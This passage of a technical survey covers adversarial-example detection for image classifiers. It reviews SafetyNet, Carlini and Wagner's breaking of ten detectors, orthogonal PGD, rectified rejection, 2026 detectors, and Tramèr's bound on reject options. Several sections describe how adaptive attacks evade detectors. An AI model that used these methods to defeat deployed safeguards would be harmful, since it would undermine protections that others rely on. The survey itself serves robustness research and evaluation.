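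The $L_2$ results on SVHN also change strangely with the budget. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 2 increased the calibrated network's thresholded robust error under the confidence-seeking search only from 19.7% to 21.9%. The share of images on which the search found a wrong label of any confidence rose much more, from 54.5% to 88.0%. The larger budget may have allowed many new wrong labels but hardly any confident ones. Given what happened with larger changes per pixel, it is at least as plausible that the search missed confident ones.

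Later tests with standard attacks do not resolve the question. In *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023) compared calibrated training with an ensemble of networks and with their own method based on error-correcting codes. They attacked each system with PGD from a public software library, apparently without aiming for high confidence. On MNIST, the calibrated network rejected every attacked image at any threshold above zero, even with changes of 0.3 per pixel, so it gave no accepted wrong answers. But standard PGD had produced an error of only 0.2% at that budget in the original MNIST tests, so it was already known that calibrated training resists this weak attack.

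Fentham and colleagues also tested the MNIST network on images that had not been attacked. A threshold of 0.2 rejected only 0.04% of clean digits, but it rejected all images of random noise and 99% of pictures of clothing. The low confidence on these images is real, because the test does not depend on an attack's search succeeding. The network seems to have learned to be unsure about most inputs that do not resemble its training data. However, an attacker needs only one confident mistake near each image, and testing on random noise and pictures of clothing is a poor way to find one.

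## Detectors with a separate score

A developer can add a detector with its own score instead of retraining the classifier to lower its confidence. The attacker then has to find one small perturbation that produces both a wrong label and a normal-looking score. Several researchers expected these two goals to conflict, and many of their tests seemed to confirm this, but the conflict usually disappeared when someone designed an attack for that detector.

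### Abnormal patterns inside the network

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, gave a reason to expect the conflict. They hypothesized that an adversarial example can change the label only by producing an unusual pattern of outputs in a late layer of the classifier, where each unit outputs either zero or a positive number. Their detector rounds these outputs to a few levels, in the simplest case "on" and "off", and compares the resulting pattern with stored patterns from clean and attacked images.

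In their experiments, adversarial examples with high confidence in the wrong class had the most abnormal patterns. Attacks that stopped just past the class boundary were harder to detect, but they left the classifier's confidence split between two classes. A detector combined with a confidence threshold should therefore catch both kinds.

Lu and colleagues measured confidence by dividing the second-highest class probability by the highest. An image with 60% for dog and 15% for cat has a ratio of 0.25. On CIFAR-10 they rejected every image with a ratio above 0.25, including 7.2% of the clean images. They then attacked the classifier and the detector together, and did the same with an older detector by Metzen and colleagues, a small neural network that reads the classifier's inner layers. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples that the system misclassified and accepted:

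| Attack on classifier and detector | SafetyNet | SafetyNet with confidence test | Older detector | Older detector with confidence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels changed ($L_0$) | 19.7 | 9.9 | 20.7 | 19.7 |
| Small Euclidean change ($L_2$) | 18.7 | 7.3 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| Single gradient step | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| DeepFool, which stops at the class boundary | 22.0 | 8.3 | 96.2 | 35.4 |

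For SafetyNet, the confidence test cut the attacker's success by at least half in every row. The results for the older detector weaken the general argument, because the $L_0$ and $L_2$ attacks on it produced images with an average confidence of about 96%, as high as that of clean images, and the confidence test stopped very few of them. So an adversarial example can be classified with high confidence and still pass a detector. The conflict that Lu and colleagues observed may come from their detector, or from the difficulty of searching for examples that evade it.

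Lu and colleagues made that search difficult on purpose. Rounding removes the gradient, and the detector's measure of similarity falls so quickly with distance that its score is almost flat unless a pattern nearly matches a stored one. They call this "gradient obfuscation" and count it as a strength. To attack the detector at all, they had to replace it with a smoothed copy, and the smoother the copy, the less it resembled the original. A failed attack on such a copy is weak evidence that no adversarial example exists. They also argue that the attacker's problem is intractable because the set of acceptable images can fall into disconnected pieces. But attacks on ordinary networks usually succeed without any guarantee of finding the best solution.

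### Ten detectors in 2017

In the same year, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten other detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who does not know the detector exists, one who knows its design and training method but not its parameters, and one who knows everything about it, including its parameters. Their attack looks for the smallest $L_2$ change that gives the image a chosen wrong label, so many of their results are distances, not error rates at a fixed limit on the size of the change.

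| What the detector uses | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class | Detector catches 98.5% on MNIST | Succeeds every time with changes 10% larger |
| A second network that reads the image | Detector catches 98% on MNIST | Succeeds every time with changes 13% larger |
| A second network that reads inner layers | Detector catches 81% on CIFAR-10 but flags 28% of clean images | Succeeds with changes 34% larger |
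| Minor principal components of the image | Detector works on MNIST, finds no difference on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds by changing only the major components |
| Only the major principal components | – | Needs smaller changes than against an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | First stage catches 56% on CIFAR-10 but flags 40% of clean images | – |
| A statistical test on sets of images | Test finds no difference, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | – |
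| Typical values in the last hidden layer | Detector works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST with changes 86% larger |
| Disagreement between randomised copies of the network | Detector catches 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds 98% of the time, with changes 80% larger on MNIST and five times as large on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring before classification | Blurring undoes 80% of weak attacks on MNIST | Succeeds with changes no larger than before |

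Several detectors failed on CIFAR-10 even against the unaware attacker. The first two could catch 70% of attacks there only by also flagging 40% of clean images. The earlier tests had used weaker attacks, and the detector that reads inner layers (the older one in the SafetyNet comparison) had caught 99% of those.

The detector based on minor principal components relied on a property of the MNIST dataset to tell clean digits from attacked ones. Pixels near the border of an MNIST image are almost always zero, and ordinary attacks change them slightly. An attacker who leaves those pixels unchanged removes the signal.

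The detector that checks for typical values in the last hidden layer tests an idea close to the SafetyNet hypothesis. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples looked more typical of their new class than the original images did of their true class. By this measure, an attack that changes the label may make the last hidden layer's values look more typical.

One detector compares randomised copies of the network and treats disagreement between them as a sign of an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it by combining the classifier and the detector into one function, which had worked against other detectors, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They traced the failure to a term that varied over several orders of magnitude, which left no good way to balance fooling the classifier against evading the detector. They then looked for an image that many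 fixed copies of the network would all mislabel in the same way, so that the copies would agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The first attack was also adaptive, but on its own it would have made the detector look fairly effective.

They consider this detector the only one of the ten that they did not completely break. The fivefold increase on CIFAR-10 brought the average $L_2$ change to 1.1, which was still invisible to people. An evaluation with a fixed $L_2$ budget of 0.5 could have counted many of these attacks as failures, so its result would have depended on the budget chosen.

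An attacker does not always need the detector's parameters. Carlini and Wagner used separate data to train their own copy of the detector with an extra class, then attacked the copy. The resulting images fooled the original 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than the same procedure needed against an undefended network.

### Two goals in one search

The obvious way to pursue two goals is to add them. Let $L(x')$ be a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong label, and let $d(x')$ be the detector's suspicion, with values below zero accepted. The attacker minimises

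$$L(x') + \lambda\, d(x'),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the detector.

A low sum does not guarantee that the attacker has met both goals. Suppose that the label also changes when $L$ falls below zero, and that $\lambda$ is 1. An image with $L=1$ and $d=-5$ has a sum of $-4$, while one with $L=-1$ and $d=-1$ has a sum of $-2$. The search would choose the first image, which the classifier still labels correctly, although only the second is a successful attack. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this perturbation waste, because the search has used part of its perturbation budget to lower a score that was already low enough.

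A different $\lambda$ may fix the balance, but the attacker does not know the right value in advance. A value that works near the end of the search may be wrong at the start, since the two losses change at different rates. The search can stall wherever the two gradients cancel, even if the classifier still labels the image correctly or the detector still flags it as suspicious.

Bryniarski and colleagues work on one goal at a time. At each step, their selective attack lowers the classifier's loss if the image does not yet have the wrong label, and lowers the detector's suspicion if it does. This avoids the waste, but a step towards one goal can undo progress towards the other. Their orthogonal attack removes the part of each step that would do so. If $a$ is the gradient for the current goal and $b$ the gradient for the other, the attack moves along

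$$a_\perp = a - \frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}\,b.$$

For example, let the best direction for changing the label be $(1,\,0)$ and the best direction for lowering the detector's score be $(-0.8,\,0.6)$. A full step in the first direction moves 0.8 units backward along the second. The orthogonal step is $(0.36,\,0.48)$, which gains 0.36 units on the label and, for a small step, leaves the detector's score unchanged.

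The researchers tested their attacks on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. One plants "honeypots" in the classifier during training, which lure attacks towards perturbations that the detector recognises. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's internal activations. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a twin that sees a transformed version of the image. The last detector looks for unusual relations between neighbouring pixels, a technique from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. To save computing time, the researchers ran only the orthogonal attack on this last detector. The table gives the attacker's best result when the detector flags 5% or 50% of clean images:

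| Detector | Attack success in the original paper | Change of 0.01, 5% flagged | Change of 0.01, 50% flagged | Change of 0.031, 5% flagged | Change of 0.031, 50% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 2% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 44% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 77% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

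At the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, every attack succeeded when the detectors flagged 5% of clean images. Each attack also had to produce one particular wrong class, chosen at random, which is harder than producing any wrong class. A stricter threshold would not have saved the detectors. A system that discarded half of its clean images would still have accepted between 62% and 98% of the attacked ones. (For the honeypots, the paper's text gives a success rate above 99.9% at this setting, but its table gives 92% to 93%.)

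For the steganalysis detector, Bryniarski and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same pixel statistics instead of rebuilding the original group of classifiers. They therefore tested whether those statistics reliably indicate an attack, more than the published detector itself. For the honeypots and Dense Layer Analysis, they sent the attacked images to the original developers, who confirmed the results.

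The stronger attack differed between detectors. On Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, the selective attack succeeded on 83% of images and the orthogonal attack on 37%. Against the honeypots, with half of the clean images flagged, the orthogonal attack reached 93% and the selective attack 51%. Testing with only one attack could have considerably overstated a detector's robustness. The researchers warn against applying their method without adapting it to the detector.

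### Rectified rejection

All these detectors are meant to separate attacked images from clean ones. An adversarially trained classifier gets many attacked images right, so rejecting every attacked image would discard correct answers. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* therefore proposes rejecting likely errors, whatever their cause. Its ideal score is true confidence, the probability $p_y(x)$ that the network assigns to the correct class.

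The paper's adversarially trained network classified 53.6% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. When the threshold was set at 95% TPR, accuracy on accepted images was 57.2% using ordinary confidence and 88.8% using true confidence. A deployed system cannot compute true confidence, so the researchers trained a second network to estimate it.

This small network uses the classifier's own features and outputs a number $A(x)$ between 0 and 1. The estimate, called rectified confidence, is

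$$R(x) = A(x)\,\max_k p_k(x).$$

The ideal value of $A(x)$ is $A^*(x) = p_y(x)/\max_k p_k(x)$, which is 1 when the classifier is right and less than 1 when it is wrong. Training uses attacked images for both networks, and an extra loss term pulls $R(x)$ towards $p_y(x)$.

The paper proves that right and wrong answers separate under two conditions. Write $c$ for the ordinary confidence and let $\xi$ be a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The first condition is that $A(x)$ is within $\xi/2$ of its ideal value (the paper also allows a similar limit on their ratio). The second is that $c$ exceeds $1/(2-\xi)$. If the classifier is right, $A^*(x)=1$ and

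$$R(x) \ge \Big(1-\frac{\xi}{2}\Big)c > \frac12.$$

If it is wrong, the true class has at most $1-c$, so

$$R(x) \le p_y(x) + \frac{\xi}{2}\,c \le 1-\Big(1-\frac{\xi}{2}\Big)c < \frac12.$$

With $\xi=0.1$, the second network must be accurate to within 0.05 and the confidence must exceed 0.526. With $\xi=0.8$, its error can be as large as 0.4, but the confidence must exceed 0.833.

The proof does not limit what an attacker can do to $A(x)$. Suppose an attacker finds an input that the classifier gets wrong with confidence 0.9 and for which the second network outputs 0.95. The ideal output there is at most 0.11, so the error is at least 0.84. The theorem requires an error below 0.5, so it does not apply. Nobody can check this condition on a new image, because the ideal value depends on the true label.

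The researchers estimate that learning $A(x)$ with $\xi=0.1$ is about as hard as a classification problem with 20 classes, and that 70% to 90% of test images might meet the condition. They base that estimate on accuracies on ordinary images. They compare training a second network that must stay accurate everywhere within the budget to training a provably robust classifier, which is the problem rejection was supposed to make easier.

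The learned score was only slightly better than ordinary confidence. Under a 100-step PGD attack with ten restarts, using it raised accuracy on accepted images from 57.3% to 58.2%. Under the ten-step attack, accuracy with the learned score was 58.4%, which closes about 4% of the gap between ordinary and true confidence.

The system looked much better under AutoAttack, with accuracy rising from 48.6% on all images to 84.3% on accepted ones. When AutoAttack fails to change a label, it returns the clean image. Every correctly classified image in that test was therefore clean, and the system only had to separate clean images from attacked images that were not optimized for a high score.

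The researchers also designed attacks on the classifier and the rejector together. They tried five combined losses, with 500 steps and ten restarts each, and report that rectified rejection still did better than the alternatives. They also searched for the smallest change that fooled both parts, measured by the largest change to any pixel, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, fooling the classifier alone took a change of 15.0, while fooling both took 38.6, compared with 37.5 for the best alternative.

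These distances probably overstate the protection. An attack counted as successful only if its rejector score was above the median for the training images, but a threshold at 95% TPR accepts any score above the lowest 5% for correctly classified images. An attacker facing that threshold could have stopped sooner.

In their 2023 comparison, Chen and colleagues measured a robust accuracy with detection of 48.8% for rectified rejection on CIFAR-10, against 50.0% for an adversarially trained network with an ordinary confidence threshold. The 1.2-point difference is too small to conclude that rectified rejection does harm, but there is no sign of a benefit.

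### Detectors published in 2026

Four detectors from 2026 differ in how they set a threshold and in what their attackers knew. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) protects CLIP, which classifies images by matching them to text. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduces SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests batches of images instead of single ones. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts an existing detector to a new classifier, so a developer who replaces the classifier doesn't have to train another detector from scratch.

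| Detector | Threshold | Did the attack target the detector? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoteAlign | From 50,000 clean images, aiming for at most 0.1% false alarms | No | Catches 99.97% of successful PGD attacks and flags 0.027% of clean images |
| SAEgis | From 100 clean images, aiming for 2% false alarms | No | Catches 97% of attacks on average when the type of image and attack is familiar |
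| USAD | From random reshuffling of clean and new images, aiming for 5% false alarms per batch | Yes, in a separate test | Catches 81.8% of batches of ten attacked images |
| GraphRectify | Main measure (AUC) needs none | Yes | Higher overall AUC than a detector trained from scratch |

VoteAlign has the most carefully set threshold. With 95% certainty, no more than 0.1% of future clean images will score above it, provided they resemble the held-out clean images. This rule adjusts for the use of a fixed held-out set, which the usual 99% TPR threshold does not.

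Wan and Yang claim their 99.97% detection rate only for attacks that target the classifier. The attacker in their tests has full access to the classifier and may change each pixel value by up to 3/255, but optimises only for a wrong label, and the detector scores the images afterwards. The rate should be compared with the figures for unaware attackers in the 2017 study, where a detector that caught 98.5% of such attacks caught none from an attacker who knew about it.

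Nothing in VoteAlign's design appears to rule out a joint attack. It averages the outputs of three small networks that take CLIP's features as input, and flags an image only if both this average and a linear classifier mark it as suspicious. All of these parts have usable gradients. Requiring both to agree greatly reduces false alarms, but it also means an attacker needs to evade only the average or the linear classifier, not both.

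Even attacks that ignore the detector can differ greatly in how easy they are to catch. In the same comparison, the strongest competing detector caught 95.6% of PGD attacks but only 59.1% of attacks from a PGD variant with a different loss. VoteAlign caught 99.5% of the variant's attacks, which is good evidence that it does not depend on the exact attack in its training data.

SAEgis uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a small number of active features from a large set. The researchers pick the 256 features that respond most strongly to attacked images, count how many are active in a new image, and flag the image if the count is too high. The attacks used perturbations constructed on other models and intended to transfer to this one, but none was designed to keep the count low.

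The SAEgis threshold is imprecise because it is set on only 100 clean images. If two of them exceed it, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. A change in the type of image has a larger effect, since the threshold limits false alarms only while clean images stay similar to those used to set it. In one test, the researchers prepared a single-layer version of the detector on everyday photographs and applied it to medical images. Its precision, the share of flagged images that were really attacked, fell to 69.1%. It caught 92 of the 100 attacked images, so it must also have flagged about 41 of the 100 clean ones, when the target was two. Combining three layers reduced this to about 13.

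Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested GraphRectify against a more demanding attacker, using four attacks that targeted the classifier and the detector together, on three image datasets. The results support their claim that transferring a detector usually works better than training a new one, except when very little data is available. But the results are AUCs, and a user can't determine from an AUC how many attacks would succeed at 99% TPR.

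USAD tests whether a batch of recent images differs from a reference set of clean ones. It measures how widely the images' features spread, and how much the features vary when the detector adds random noise to each image. It flagged every batch of ten images attacked with ordinary PGD at 4/255 on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues also ran an attack that tried to make the batch look normal. The detection rate fell to 81.8% for batches of ten but was 99.8% for batches of 20 and 100% for batches of 30. When the detector used only the spread of the features, its detection rate for batches of ten fell from 100% to 18.6%.

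Of the four, USAD gives the most direct evidence of resistance to an attacker who knows the detector, though these figures come from only one kind of adaptive attack. It also solves a different problem, since it flags whole batches and does not identify the attacked images. An attacker who needs only a few wrong answers can hide the attacked images among clean ones. When only ten of the 50 images in a batch were attacked with ordinary PGD, which does not try to avoid detection, USAD flagged 35% of the batches.

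## What theory says a rejecting classifier can achieve

In 2022, Tramèr proved that if computing time does not matter, a reject option can at most double the perturbation budget that a classifier withstands at a given error rate. Developers of detectors usually assume that rejecting an attacked image is easier than classifying it, and this result limits how much easier it can be.

### From a rejecting classifier to an ordinary one

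Let $g$ be a system with a reject option. Call an image safe if $g$ accepts the clean version with the right label and accepts no wrong answer anywhere within the budget $\varepsilon$. The robust error with detection is the share of images that are not safe. Tramèr uses $g$ to build a classifier $F$ that always answers. Given an image $x'$, which an attacker may have altered, $F$ takes these steps:

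1. Run $g$ on $x'$. If $g$ accepts it, return that class.
2. If $g$ rejects $x'$, search for any image within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ that $g$ accepts, and return the class that $g$ gives it.
3. If no such image exists, return a random class.

Suppose that $x$ is safe and that the attacker has moved it by at most $\varepsilon/2$, to $x'$. If $g$ accepts $x'$, the answer is right, because $x'$ is within $\varepsilon$ of a safe image. If $g$ rejects $x'$, there is always something for step 2 to find, because the clean image $x$ is itself within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ and $g$ accepts it. The search may find a different accepted image $z$ instead, but by the triangle inequality

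$$d(x,z)\;\le\; d(x,x')+d(x',z)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon.$$

So $z$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of the safe image, and since $g$ accepts it, its class must be right. $F$ therefore classifies every safe image correctly under any attack of size up to $\varepsilon/2$, which means that

$$R_{\varepsilon/2}(F)\;\le\;R^{\mathrm{rej}}_{\varepsilon}(g).$$

A one-dimensional example shows why the guarantee holds only up to half the budget. Suppose the clean image, a cat, is at 0 on a line and $\varepsilon=8$. The system answers "cat" between $-3$ and 3, answers "dog" from 9 upwards and rejects everything else, so no shift within the budget makes it answer "dog". If the attacker moves the image to 4, $F$ searches from 0 to 8 and finds only "cat". If the attacker moves it to 6, $F$ searches from 2 to 10 and may return "dog".

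Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because turning one valid message into the other takes three flips. The receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer valid message.

In the invented test set of 1,000 images, the robust error with detection was 40.9%, so $F$ would have a standard robust error of at most 40.9% at half the budget. A low thresholded robust error doesn't guarantee this, because a system can lower it by rejecting clean images, and step 2 may find no accepted image near those. The system that scored 0% by rejecting all its mistakes had only 594 safe images, so $F$ is guaranteed to be right only on those.

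The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. It does not cover adversarial patches, whose size researchers usually measure by the number of adjacent pixels altered.

### An impractical search with practical implications

Nobody can run step 2 reliably on a neural network. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and each can take up to nine values within a search radius of 4/255, giving about $10^{2931}$ candidate images. A gradient search is much faster, but it can get stuck before it reaches an accepted image. An attacker can tolerate failures on some images, but $F$ requires the search to succeed on every safe image that $g$ rejects after an attack.

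However, the construction needs no additional training data, because $F$ uses $g$ unchanged and does all its extra computation at inference time. Any limit on the robustness that classifiers can learn from a given amount of data therefore also applies to rejecting systems at twice the budget. (One passage in Tramèr's paper says half the budget, but the theorem implies twice.) Limits that come from computing time do not apply to rejecting systems in this way, because the construction does not bound $F$'s running time.

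This makes the theorem useful for checking published claims. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the theorem implies that a classifier, though a slow one, exists with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier Tramèr knew of that was trained without external data reached about 79%. Either the detector implies a breakthrough in robust classification, or its reported accuracy is too high.

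Tramèr doubted that unlimited computing time would make robust classification much easier, because robust classifiers seemed to be limited more by data than by computation. Adversarially trained networks could already classify all the attacked training images in CIFAR-10 correctly, but did much worse on new ones. Schmidt and colleagues had also proved, for one artificial task, that robust classification requires more data than ordinary classification, regardless of computing power.

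Later work makes this argument less secure. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the most effective recipe to date as adversarial training on synthetic images from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. The recipe needs no extra real images, so computation during training, though not when the classifier answers, has partly made up for missing data. The October 2026 version of *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that a defence that computes after receiving the input can be strictly stronger than every defence that publishes a fixed model. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions and concerns generative tasks, so it does not show that searching around an image would help an image classifier.

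Public benchmarks cannot resolve this question either. Huang and colleagues note that RobustBench excludes defences that run an optimisation loop at inference, as $F$ would, because adaptive attacks often break them. An implausible implication is therefore a strong reason to re-test a detector, but it does not prove that the detector's developers are wrong.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors whose papers reported enough to bound the robust error with detection. He compared each claim with the accuracy of a leading robust classifier at half the budget. Twelve of the 14 claims implied a better classifier than any he knew of. The table gives the eight claims for CIFAR-10, under the names of the detectors' developers:

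| Detector | Budget $\varepsilon$ | Claimed robust accuracy with detection at $\varepsilon$ | Best classifier at $\varepsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | $L_2$, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | $L_2$, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | $L_2$, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | $L_2$, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Ma and Liu | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
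| Roth and colleagues | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues | $L_\infty$, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Li and colleagues | $L_\infty$, 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

Miller and colleagues claimed a robust accuracy with detection of 75% for $L_2$ changes of up to 2.9. This would imply that a slow classifier exists with 75% accuracy for changes of up to half that size, 1.45. The best known classifier had 30% accuracy at that size, 45 percentage points lower.

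On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues allowed $L_2$ changes of up to 8.9 and still claimed at least 74%. That limit exceeds the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often replace the image with a genuine example of another class, which a detector should accept.

Nine of the 12 claims exceeded the benchmark by at least 11 points and the other three by only 2 to 7, so "far beyond the state of the art" describes the nine better. The true gaps may be larger, because Tramèr usually had to rely on his pessimistic upper bound on the error. He attributes the excess mainly to tests with fixed attacks, and notes that other researchers later broke many of these detectors completely.

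Classifiers have become more robust since then. Tramèr's CIFAR-10 benchmark came from work by Rebuffi and colleagues, whose best 2021 network trained without extra real images has 64.58% robust accuracy at 8/255 on RobustBench. The current leader, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has 73.71%. The network with 75.28% in Bunzel's survey ranks second because another attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97% under AutoAttack.

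These gains do not make the boldest claims plausible. Robust accuracy can only fall as the budget grows, so a result at a smaller budget is enough to make the comparison:

- Lee and colleagues' claim implies 81% at 10/255, and Li and colleagues' implies 80% at 13/255. Today's best networks reach about 75% at 8/255.
- Yin and colleagues' claim implies 90% for $L_2$ changes of up to 0.85. Wu, Song and colleagues reach 86.06% at 0.5.
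- Ma and Liu's claim implies 96% at 2/255. The network with 74.97% at 8/255 classifies only 95.76% of images correctly even when they are clean.

A claim that passes the check can still be wrong. Confidence-calibrated training kept 43.7% on CIFAR-10 when tested with only the backtracking attack. That result implies only an unremarkable classifier at 4/255, so it passes the check, but the stronger attack of 2023 lowered it to 27.7%.

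Certified defences avoid the problem of weak attacks because their robust accuracy rests on a mathematical proof for each image. Zhang and colleagues certified a classifier's accuracy at 39% for perturbations up to 4/255 and 33% up to 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues certified a rejecting system at 37% for 8/255 and 32% for 16/255. Tramèr takes this close match as evidence that, with current techniques, rejection roughly doubles the perturbation budget a defence can handle at a given robust accuracy. He also warns that more computing time clearly helps certification, since a computer with unlimited time could check every permitted perturbation.

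### Rejecting everything near the boundary

A reject option can also achieve the full factor of two. Chen and colleagues start from a classifier $f$ with two classes and reject every input within a distance $\delta\varepsilon$ of the boundary between them. Here $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1, not a perturbation. If rejection counts as an error only for clean inputs, which is the case $\alpha=0$ of the robustness curve, their theorem gives

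$$R^{\mathrm{rej}}_{\varepsilon}(f_\delta)\;\le\;R_{\varepsilon'}(f),\qquad \varepsilon'=\max\{\delta,\,1-\delta\}\,\varepsilon.$$

The best choice is $\delta=1/2$, which gives $\varepsilon'=\varepsilon/2$, because a narrower band leaves the attacker less distance to cross and a wider one rejects more clean images. The bound is tight, so for some simple data no rejecting system can do better.

Suppose $f$ correctly classifies every point within $\varepsilon/2$ of an image $x$. The system accepts $x$, because the decision boundary is more than $\varepsilon/2$ away. Now suppose an attacker finds an input $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ that $f$ misclassifies and the system accepts. Since the system accepts $x'$, $f$ must give every point within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ the same wrong label. But the midpoint between $x$ and $x'$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both, so $f$ would have to give it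 both the right label and the wrong one, which is impossible.

Tramèr proves the same result for any number of classes, using a classifier that rejects an input if any point within $\varepsilon/2$ has a different label. (He states it for any metric, but the proof needs a midpoint, which norms such as $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ provide.) Checking every such point is again infeasible for a neural network. A certified classifier can approximate the rule by rejecting whatever it cannot certify, though it will reject some inputs unnecessarily. Chen and colleagues also built a practical defence based on this idea.

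The width of the band determines how many clean images the system rejects, so a developer who fixes the TPR in advance cannot also choose $\delta=1/2$. In the earlier linear model, distance from the boundary is proportional to the margin, and a confidence threshold is exactly this kind of band. With the same bell curve of margins and an attacker who can shift them by 4, the robust error with detection is:

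| Margin at the threshold | TPR | Robust error with detection |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 50.0% |
| 0.20 | 99% | 46.8% |
| 0.83 | 95% | 37.1% |
| 2.00 (half the attacker's shift) | 83.4% | 21.2% |
| 3.00 | 69.3% | 34.5% |

The best threshold lowers the error by almost 29 points, but it rejects one correct answer in six. The threshold at 99% TPR lowers the error by only about three points.

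The figures for CIFAR-10 suggest a similar drop in TPR. Tramèr's construction turns a classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 into a rejecting system with at least 79% at 8/255, where comparable classifiers without a reject option have about 64%. Its accuracy on clean images is also 79%, because it rejects every correctly classified image that has a neighbour within 4/255 that the classifier labels differently. Similar networks by Rebuffi and colleagues classify about 88.5% of clean images correctly, so the system would reject roughly one correct answer in nine, giving a TPR of about 89%.

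### Seeing the test inputs before deciding what to reject

Both constructions fix the rejection rule before the attacker acts. Stronger guarantees are possible if the system can first examine the inputs it has to classify. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies this setting with two classes and an attacker who may submit any input, however far from the original.

The system first trains a classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled examples. The attacker, who knows $h$ and the algorithm, then takes $n$ ordinary test inputs and replaces as many as desired. Finally, the system sees the resulting test set without labels and decides which inputs to answer. The method, called Rejectron, repeats one step:

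1. Look for another classifier of the same type that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs not yet rejected.
2. If one exists, reject every input on which the two disagree and search again. Otherwise stop.

The main assumption is that some classifier in a known class labels everything correctly. That classifier agrees with $h$ on the training examples, so it is always a candidate in step 1. The method therefore cannot stop while $h$ is still wrong on many accepted test inputs. The method also never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects ordinary test inputs, which come from the same distribution.

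With probability at least $1-\theta$, the share of test inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong is at most

$$\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\theta},$$

and so is the share of the original, unaltered test inputs that it would reject. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For $d=10$ and $n=100{,}000$, $\gamma$ is about 5.9%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 4.6 million labelled examples and as many test inputs. For a neural network with millions of weights, $d$ is usually so large that the bound exceeds 100% on any ordinary dataset.

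Goldwasser and colleagues explain why the unlabelled test set is essential. If a system with a fixed rule, such as a threshold set in advance on clean data, accepts even one input that it misclassifies, an attacker can submit that input a thousand times and bring the error rate to 100%. Rejectron can use the test set to detect that the training data leave this input's label open, and reject all the copies.

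The guarantees limit rejections of ordinary inputs but not of the test set as a whole, because an attacker can fill the test set with inputs that the system ought to reject. The limit covers all ordinary inputs, so it resembles a clean rejection rate more than a TPR. A developer can choose the permitted rejection rate $r$, but a lower rate weakens the bound on errors. Apart from logarithmic factors, that bound is proportional to $d/(nr)$, so halving $r$ doubles it.

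Only more data can improve both rates, and for some classes their sum provably cannot fall faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$. If even the best classifier in the class is wrong on a share $\eta$ of inputs, the sum cannot in general fall below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is 10% when $\eta$ is 1%.

*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) combines the two lines of work. It applies Tramèr's results to systems that see the unlabelled test inputs and face only small perturbations, and proves that such systems can learn from fewer examples.

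### Deciding on one input at a time

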